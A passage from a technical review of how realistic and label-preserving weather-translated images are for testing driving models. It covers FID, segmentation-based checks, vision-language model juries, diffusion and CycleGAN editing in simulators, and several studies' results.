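DAIV missed more than half of the invalid images and SelfOracle missed more than two thirds, while both rejected many more valid images than invalid ones. DeepJanus generated its house numbers in black and white, and both validators rejected nearly all of them, whether valid or not. The invalid ones account for 30 of DAIV's 40 correct rejections and all 29 of SelfOracle's. Neither validator rejected any of the 19 invalid digits or the 6 invalid ImageNet pictures.

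Riccio and Tonella explain that people check what an image means, whereas the validators check whether it resembles the training data. A little noise on the black background of a digit doesn't matter to a person, but it is unlike anything in the training set. On ImageNet, the autoencoder had learned so many textures and edges that it could reconstruct almost any picture, even jumbles of parts that people didn't recognize as any object. Driving footage is closer to ImageNet than to digits on a black background in its variety of textures and edges.

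A validator trained on the driving model's sunny frames would reject realistic snow images along with unrealistic ones, just as DeepRoad's input validator rejected most real snow images. The tester would have to train it on photographs of real snow instead. It could then help assess realism, but it would still accept a realistic snowy frame with a displaced road, because it never receives the source image. Riccio and Tonella conclude that test generators need a separate mechanism for preserving labels.

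### Scores for realism and for preserved content

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the most common numerical score for generated images. It compares two collections, such as real snowy photographs and translated ones. A network trained to classify photographs first turns every image into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its features. For each collection, the program then calculates the mean μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. With r for real and t for translated,

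FID = ‖μ_r − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_t − 2(Σ_r Σ_t)^{1/2})

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the translated ones a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, FID would be 4 + 1 = 5. Lower is better, and 0 means that the two collections have the same mean and covariance.

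FID is computed without the source images. Shuffling the translations, so that every sunny frame was paired with a snowy image of a different road, would leave FID unchanged but make nearly every pair useless. Like the adversarial loss, FID can even improve when the translator erases cars. It also scores a whole set of images, so it can't identify which frames a tester should discard.

One-class targeted semantic segmentation (OC-TSS) measures more directly whether a translated image preserves the original's label. A segmentation network marks one task-relevant class in both the original and translated images, such as the road for lane keeping or vehicles for detection. The score measures how well the two marked areas agree, for example using intersection over union.

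This kind of score has two weaknesses in a weather test. The segmentation network may fail in snow, so a low score can mean that the network failed to detect the road, not that the translator moved it. The score can also stay high after an important change, because most of a road's pixels lie just in front of the car, while the bend that determines the steering may occupy a narrow strip near the horizon. If the translator moved only the bend, the overlap would still be large.

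Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*, studied whether quality scores help predict how driving models behave. They used pix2pix and CycleGAN to make simulator images look like photographs, with matching simulated and real images for comparison. They tested the driving models on vehicle detection and lane keeping.

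The better translator depended on the task, and the established scores didn't consistently correlate with the models' behaviour. Scores that the researchers adapted to each task, by accounting for the objects that matter for it, correlated more strongly. This makes sense because a lane-keeping model may tolerate a badly drawn car that would ruin a test of a vehicle detector. A tester who picked the translator with the lowest FID could therefore pick the wrong one. However, the experiment didn't change the weather, so it doesn't show which score works best for snow or night.

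### A jury of vision-language models

A newer approach uses general-purpose AI models in place of human raters. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers et al., 2026) used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The team edited each of 40 clear-day images from ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in good and bad conditions, to show fog, rain, snow and night.

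They compared six editing methods. Two are libraries of programmed effects, imgaug and albumentations. The other four are models that follow a written instruction: Qwen Image Edit Plus from Alibaba, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, GPT-Image-1 from OpenAI and Flux Kontext from Black Forest Labs. None of the six is a GAN trained to translate between two collections of images, so the results don't show how well UNIT or MUNIT would have done.

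Each judge received the original and the edited image and had to accept or reject the edit. To accept it, the judge had to find both that the condition looked realistic and that the scene was otherwise unchanged, apart from things that the weather would naturally hide. The judges also rated 40 real photographs of each condition. These are the acceptance rates for the three best editors and the real photographs:

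| Images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 99% | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen | 98% | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini | 92% | 87% | 86% | 96% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 92% | 82% | 86% | 84% |

Flux did as well as Qwen on snow but reached only 18 percent at night, apparently because it made the scenes too dark. Across all conditions, the programmed effects from imgaug scored 26 percent and those from albumentations scored 24 percent. Both did best in fog, at 62 and 64 percent, because a simple loss of contrast looks a little like fog. Albumentations' snow scored 3 percent.

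The judges rejected some real photographs of rain and snow. Ruck and colleagues suggest that light rain or a thin cover of snow may not look convincing, or that some photographs are mislabeled. They therefore treat the scores for real photographs as practical ceilings. They also warn that an editor might score well by drawing more dramatic weather than most real photographs show.

Qwen's average scores are close to those of the real photographs, but the judges disagreed sharply. Gemini accepted 99 percent of the real photographs and 85 percent of Qwen's images. Claude and GPT-4o together accepted 94 percent of the real photographs and almost 100 percent of Qwen's images, even though the edited images also had to keep the scene unchanged. Their higher acceptance rate for edited images suggests that these two judges responded to obvious weather. It's also possible that Gemini rejected too many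 edited images. Ruck and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the same images, so we can't tell which judge was closer to human opinion.

They argue that the scores are more reliable for ranking methods than as absolute measures. The four editing models ranked in the same order whether the scores came from Gemini alone, the other two judges, or all three. The judges also didn't seem to favour their own company's products. Gemini, for instance, gave images from Google's editor lower scores than the judges did on average.

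The single accept-or-reject decision covers both realism and label preservation, but Ruck and colleagues later used language models to sort the reasons for rejection. Of all rejections, 80 percent were only for an unrealistic appearance and 9 percent only for a changed scene. For imgaug, 97.5 percent of rejections were for appearance alone, while for GPT-Image-1 and Qwen, 74 and 67 percent were for a changed scene alone.

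For a weather test, the reasons for rejection matter more than the overall ranking, because a tester may easily spot an unrealistic image but miss that a realistic one shows a slightly different street. Of Qwen's roughly 25 rejections in 480 judgements, about 17 reported only a changed scene, or 3 to 4 percent of all judgements, compared with about 10 percent for GPT-Image-1. The real number of changed scenes could be higher, because nobody tested whether the judges would notice a lane that had shifted by a few pixels.

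The team also calculated a score that doesn't use the judges. Two image networks, CLIP and DINOv3, convert every image into a list of numbers x. For each condition k, the real photographs have a mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ_k, and the distance of an edited image from them is

d_k(x) = √((x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k))

A deviation adds more to the Mahalanobis distance if real photographs seldom vary in that direction. The score is this distance minus the same distance calculated for all bad-weather photographs together, so that features common to every street scene matter less. Unlike FID, it gives a value for each image.

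On average, the four editing models were again closer to real photographs than the programmed effects, with CLIP distances of 47 to 100 compared with 202 and 300. But GPT-Image-1 came first, ahead of Qwen and Gemini. At night, every method's images were 65 to 110 times as far from real photographs as a held-out set of real photographs was, even though the jury accepted 96 percent of the night images from the two best editors.

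Ruck and colleagues blame the score, which may depend too much on overall colour and brightness and take no account of whether headlights and street lamps are in sensible places. They checked some of the cases with the largest disagreement and found the jury's verdicts more plausible. The jury may instead have missed something in the night scenes that the networks detected. The comparison is also unfair to the edited images, because the held-back photographs came from the same dataset as the photographs that defined the mean. Like FID, this score does not use the source image, so neither explanation would settle whether the road stayed in place.

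### Comparing errors on translated and real images

All of these methods substitute for directly checking whether a driving model makes the same errors in translated snow as in real snow. Such comparisons are rare for GAN-made weather, and the closest evidence comes from other kinds of artificial weather. Ruck and colleagues report that in 2019 von Bernuth and colleagues rebuilt street scenes in 3D, added snow and fog according to physical rules, and found that object detectors got worse by about as much as in real conditions.

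A model's score can drop by a similar amount on real and translated images even when its errors differ. A detector could lose ten points in real fog because it misses distant cars, and ten points in translated fog because the translator has smeared nearby ones. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to compare errors by object, distance and type, or at least check whether several models rank in the same order on real and translated images.

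Training results can't replace this comparison either, because an image can be useful for training without being realistic enough for a fair test. Ruck and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which style transfer prepared detectors for real bad weather better than GAN images did, but Lambertenghi and colleagues had considered style transfer too distorting for their benchmark.

ACDC would allow a direct comparison for segmentation, because it pairs photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness with clear-weather photographs of the same places. A tester could translate a clear photograph into snow, run the segmentation network on the translated and real snowy photographs, and compare where it fails to identify the road. If it failed only on the translated image, the translation would be the likely cause. The comparison would work best for roads, buildings and other fixed parts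 of the scene, because the cars would differ between the two visits. The camera position and snow depth would never match exactly either, so a single pair would prove little, but a consistent difference over hundreds of pairs would show how far to trust the translator.

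## Diffusion models and translation inside a driving simulator

DeepRoad and TACTIC need video of every condition they test, and they only compare predictions on stored frames. A tester who wants a dust storm must first find footage of one, and still can't learn whether the car would have stayed on the road. Baresi and colleagues avoid both problems by redrawing a simulator's camera images while a model is driving. The simulator still moves the car and registers crashes. The test no longer needs an error bound on steering, because a failure is a collision or a car leaving its lane. The drawback is that the source images show a computer-drawn track instead of a real road.

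### Three ways to edit a frame

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps. A written description can guide those steps, so a model already trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures can draw a dust storm on request.

Baresi and colleagues tried three ways of applying such models to frames from the Udacity driving simulator.

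- Instruction editing: InstructPix2Pix takes a frame and an instruction such as "change season to autumn", and redraws the whole frame. Giving the instruction too much weight can damage the road, while giving the original frame too much weight can leave the edit undone.
- Inpainting: the simulator supplies an exact mask of the road, and Stable Diffusion repaints everything outside it to match a description. The road's pixels stay as they were.
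- Inpainting with refinement: a third model, ControlNet, adds noise to the inpainted frame and cleans it up again, guided by the description and by the edges in the original frame. This blends the road into its new surroundings, but it can also change the road's shape.

Plain inpainting preserves the steering label well but tests lighting poorly, because the road in a night scene would keep its daytime brightness. The driving model would mostly be tested on new surroundings rather than on the darkness that makes lane markings hard to detect.

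Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain, then chose nine of the remaining 52 conditions for the driving tests. They used an autoencoder to measure how far each condition was from the driving models' training images. Sunny, summer and afternoon were close; autumn, desert and winter were moderately far; and dust storm, forest and night were far. Some conditions, such as desert and forest, change the scenery more than the weather.

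### Rejecting frames in which the road has changed

After each edit, a program compares the road areas in the original and edited frames using OC-TSS and discards the edited frame if the score is below 0.9. Baresi and colleagues chose this threshold using 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns. These categories are coarse, so an edit that slightly tightens a bend might still pass.

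The program accepted about 52 percent of the frames from instruction editing, 88 percent from inpainting with refinement and more than 99 percent from inpainting. To check its decisions, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of original and edited frames, half of them accepted by the program and half rejected. They asked whether both frames showed the same road shape and direction of turn. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of the pairs:

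| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Program rejected | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report an error of 3 percent, which is 3 of all 87 pairs. A tester needs to know what share of the accepted frames are bad, and that is 3 of 51, or about 6 percent. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 16 percent.

The program also rejected 16 frames that people considered sound, 44 percent of the rejected frames in the table. These mistakes waste time but don't cause false faults. They also mean that the true share of valid instruction edits is probably higher than 52 percent. People disagreed with each other about 18 of the 54 rejected pairs but only 3 of the 54 accepted ones, so most of the doubtful frames never reached the test.

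### A CycleGAN as a live filter

The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per frame and could produce very different surroundings in consecutive frames. Baresi and colleagues therefore used them only to make training images for CycleGANs. This is knowledge distillation, in which a small, fast network learns to imitate a large, slow one. They trained 27 CycleGANs, one for each combination of condition and editing method, each on 2,000 pairs of images.

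During a test, the system repeats four steps:

1. The simulator draws a camera frame and pauses.
2. The CycleGAN redraws the frame in about 12 milliseconds.
3. If the frame passes the road check, the driving model receives it and predicts a steering command.
4. The simulator carries out the command, moves the car and draws the next frame from its new position.

A drive of 2,000 steps took 15.7 minutes without editing and 16.0 minutes with the CycleGAN, an increase of 2 percent. With the diffusion models running live, it took 53 to 77 minutes. Of these models, instruction editing was the fastest per frame, but its drives took the longest because the program rejected many of its frames and the model had to generate them again.

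The 2 percent figure does not include preparation. Training 36 CycleGANs, apparently including nine for a second simulator, took more than 150 hours on graphics processors. Each condition therefore requires roughly four hours of computing, plus the time to make the training images, instead of a search for footage.

Using one CycleGAN for a whole drive should keep the scene's general look steady, but the CycleGAN still translates each frame separately, so details could flicker, as in DeepRoad. Baresi and colleagues don't measure flicker. They don't report how many of the CycleGAN's frames failed the road check, and the people in their survey judged diffusion images, not the CycleGAN's copies. The 6 percent is therefore only an indirect estimate for the frames the driving models received.

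### Failures in 108 simulated drives

Baresi and colleagues tested the lane-keeping models DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, and a fourth based on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that relates all parts of an image to each other. Each model drove under every combination of nine conditions and three editing methods, for 108 drives in total. The models failed 600 times, with 519 lane departures and 81 collisions.

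| Editing method | Conditions close to training | Moderately different | Far from training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The same models failed 31 times in the simulator's own conditions, which include different times of day, rain, snow and fog. Baresi and colleagues conclude that their method exposes about 20 times as many failures. But they don't say how many drives produced the 31, and 108 drives offer many chances to fail. If each of the four models had driven once in each of four conditions, for example, there would have been 16 drives, with an average of 1.9 failures each. The edited conditions caused 5.6 per drive, which would be about three times as many. The two inpainting methods, with 2.7 and 2.6 per drive, would expose only slightly more failures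 than the simulator's own conditions.

Failures occurred in many parts of the track. Baresi and colleagues divided it into 40 sectors and counted the sectors where each model failed. With instruction editing and the three most unfamiliar conditions, Epoch failed in 87.5 percent of the sectors. No model failed in more than 17.5 percent of them in the simulator's own conditions.

Retraining gives some evidence that the failures reflect real weaknesses in the models. After 50 more rounds of training on a mixture of original and edited images, the models failed 35 percent less often on average in the simulator's own conditions, and up to 82 percent less often in fog. The simulator doesn't use the CycleGAN to draw its fog, so the models can't have improved there just by getting used to the CycleGAN's artifacts. However, Baresi and colleagues don't report results for 50 more rounds on the original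 images alone.

### Why the least realistic images caused the most failures

People rated the realism of 18 images from each editing method on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated instruction editing lowest and inpainting with refinement highest, yet instruction editing caused more than two thirds of the failures.

Baresi and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that unrealistic images may mislead a driving model even when the road is in the right place. Such failures would be weak evidence of how the model would drive on a real road. The second is that instruction editing takes the images further from the training data. The autoencoder's reconstruction error reached 0.218 for this method, against 0.078 for inpainting and 0.082 for inpainting with refinement.

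The second explanation doesn't make the failures more credible. A real dust storm would be unlike the autoencoder's training images, but so would a smeared picture of an ordinary day, and the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish between them. The two explanations could easily describe the same defect.

The results for individual models also suggest that image defects played a part. The three convolutional models failed almost eight times as often with instruction editing as with refinement (362 failures against 46), while the vision transformer failed about equally often with both (49 against 46). If instruction editing had only made driving conditions harder, the transformer would probably have failed more often too. Convolutional networks depend more on local patterns, so odd textures may have affected them more, though a single transformer isn't enough to establish this.

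The simulator could help settle the question because it can also render night scenes itself. A tester could compare the sectors where a model fails in the simulator's night scenes with those where it fails in the edited ones. Failures that occurred only in the edited scenes would be more likely to come from the editing.

### What the road check misses

On the Udacity track, the check covers only the road. An editor could add a parked car beside the lane or remove a sign without changing the score. This matters little for a model that only keeps to its lane, but a model that drives in traffic must also respond to vehicles, pedestrians and signals.

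For city driving, Baresi and colleagues therefore added pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights to the check, each with the same 0.9 threshold. They tested InterFuser, a driving system that uses three cameras and a laser scanner, in ten scenarios in the CARLA simulator. It ran no red lights and hit no vehicles when given the original images, but ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles when given the edited ones.

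Even the extended check compares only the areas that objects occupy. If the CycleGAN faded a red lamp or turned it green, the traffic light would keep its outline and the frame would pass. Some of the 25 violations could therefore be reasonable responses to a changed signal. Someone would have to look at the frames just before each violation to find out.

The laser scanner's data also stayed the same. Real dust or fog would degrade the laser measurements as well as the camera images, so the edited conditions may have been too easy in this respect.

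The method also does not change the car's grip, so in the "winter" condition a car could take an icy-looking bend as if it were dry. A snow test would need a simulator that changes both the friction and the image.

### DILLEMA's captions and counterfactual scenes

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, also set out to avoid collecting a dataset and training a GAN for every condition. Their tool edits stored images, so it doesn't test a moving car. It works in five steps:

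1. A captioning model describes the image in words.
2. A language model picks out details that can change without affecting the task, such as the weather or a car's colour.
3. The language model suggests alternatives for them.
4. It rewrites the caption, for example by replacing cloudy weather with snow.
5. ControlNet draws a new image from the caption, using the edges of the original to keep objects in place.

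DILLEMA's driving images come from SHIFT, a synthetic dataset. Five people answered each question about whether the new images still contained the important objects, and the researchers discarded questions on which fewer than four agreed.

| Object | Questions kept | Judged preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 93 | 98.9% |
| Vehicles | 24 | 100% |
| Pedestrians | 13 | 84.6% |

The pedestrian figure means that 11 of 13 answers were positive. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 98 percent, which is too uncertain for testing a pedestrian detector.

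A segmentation network was less accurate on DILLEMA's images than on the originals, falling from 99 to 90 percent for roads, from 97 to 87 percent for vehicles, and by 34 percentage points for pedestrians. DILLEMA may have removed some of the pedestrians that the network missed. Accuracy fell most for pavements, from 97 to 38 percent, but nobody asked the human judges whether the images still showed the pavements.

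In DILLEMA's tests on ImageNet photographs, people judged that 99.7 percent of 300 randomly chosen images had kept their label, but only about 83 percent of the images that a classifier got wrong. These two figures are hard to reconcile. The classifier failed on 53 percent of the images, so if 17 percent of those failures had lost their label, about 9 percent of all images should have lost theirs. A random sample of 300 would then contain about 28 such images, but people found one. Baresi and colleagues used different types of questions for the survey, which may explain part of the gap.

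### GANs and diffusion models on the same driving images

Parmar, Park and colleagues (*One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models*, 2024) compared GAN and diffusion translators on road photographs. They also built a hybrid, CycleGAN-Turbo, by further training a one-step diffusion model with losses like CycleGAN's. They measured realism with FID and changes to the scene with a structure distance, which compares the features of the source and translated images. Lower is better for both, although a translator that changed nothing would have a structure distance of zero.

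| Translator | Type | Day to night: FID | Day to night: structure | Clear to fog: FID | Clear to fog: structure | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 36.3 | 3.6 | 153.3 | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| CUT | GAN | 40.7 | 3.5 | 152.6 | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| InstructPix2Pix | Diffusion | 80.7 | 2.1 | 170.8 | 7.6 | 11.41 |
| CycleGAN-Turbo | Hybrid | 31.3 | 3.0 | 137.0 | 1.4 | 0.29 |

CycleGAN had a much better FID than InstructPix2Pix at night, but the comparison favours CycleGAN because it had trained on night photographs from BDD100K, the dataset used for scoring. InstructPix2Pix received only a written instruction. Needing such footage makes a GAN less convenient, but the network also learns from it what night looks like in that dataset. People preferred the hybrid to CycleGAN in only 54 percent of the night comparisons.

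In fog, people preferred InstructPix2Pix to the hybrid in about 69 percent of comparisons, which Parmar and colleagues attribute to its more artistic fog. But it also changed the scene far more, so a tester who chose between them by appearance would have picked the less faithful translator.

Parmar and colleagues also give one reason diffusion models can lose distant cars and street signs. Many of these models shrink an image to an eighth of its width and height before editing it, then rebuild it, and small objects may be lost in the process. The hybrid has extra connections that carry fine detail past this bottleneck. GANs can erase distant cars too, so switching to diffusion doesn't remove the need to check for missing objects.

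Other comparisons measure how useful the translated images are for training. In their 2026 study of false headlights, Li and colleagues trained detectors on real daytime images together with translated night images, then tested them on real nights in BDD100K. Daytime images alone gave an average precision of 13.8 percent. Adding CycleGAN's images lowered it to 13.2 percent, and adding InstructPix2Pix's lowered it to 10.8 percent. For traffic lights, average precision fell from 8.3 percent to 4.6 percent with CycleGAN and 3.5 percent with InstructPix2Pix. Their own multi-step translator, which penalises false lights, raised overall average precision to 17.4 percent, close to the 17.9 percent from training on real nights. Suppressing invented objects therefore seems to matter more than choosing between a GAN and a diffusion model.

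*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) reports that InstructPix2Pix edits made detectors more robust, both in CARLA and on real images. Different instructions or training methods may explain why InstructPix2Pix made training worse elsewhere.

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, tested whether adding diffusion improves a GAN. They recorded drives in CARLA and replayed them in other weather to get matched pairs of images. They then trained an extended version of UNIT, DeepRoad's translator, on these pairs. In some versions, a diffusion model first made the simulated images look more realistic.

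A detector trained with the GAN's images scored 33.0 percent on real photographs from ACDC. Adding diffusion lowered the score to 32.3 or 32.2 percent, depending on the model, and simple programmed effects gave 32.5 percent. These differences are small compared with the gap between these scores and the 36.4 percent from training on real bad weather. The diffusion images contained artifacts, especially in cyclists, and Shapiro and colleagues reduced these artifacts by blending in the simulator's original pixels.

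Newer video models address the flicker that can occur when a model translates each frame separately. In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a model that generates driving videos. They used other models to make clear-weather versions of real bad-weather videos, then trained their own to turn the clear versions back into the originals. It can generate splashing tyres and moving windshield wipers, which DeepRoad's training images left out. Training the model still requires bad-weather footage, and the training set included 7,000 videos of fog, rain and snow.

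A further round of training rewarded the model for keeping lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in place. The average overlap of these objects before and after translation rose from 0.54 to 0.69. Ning and colleagues turned off the weather instruction during this training, because fog or snow can lower the overlap by hiding an object. They compared RealWeather with other recent editors and video models, but not with CycleGAN or UNIT, and they didn't test a driving model on its output.

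RealWeather would also be harder to run in a live test, because it was built around clips of 50 frames and a simulator can't draw the next frame until the driving model has steered.
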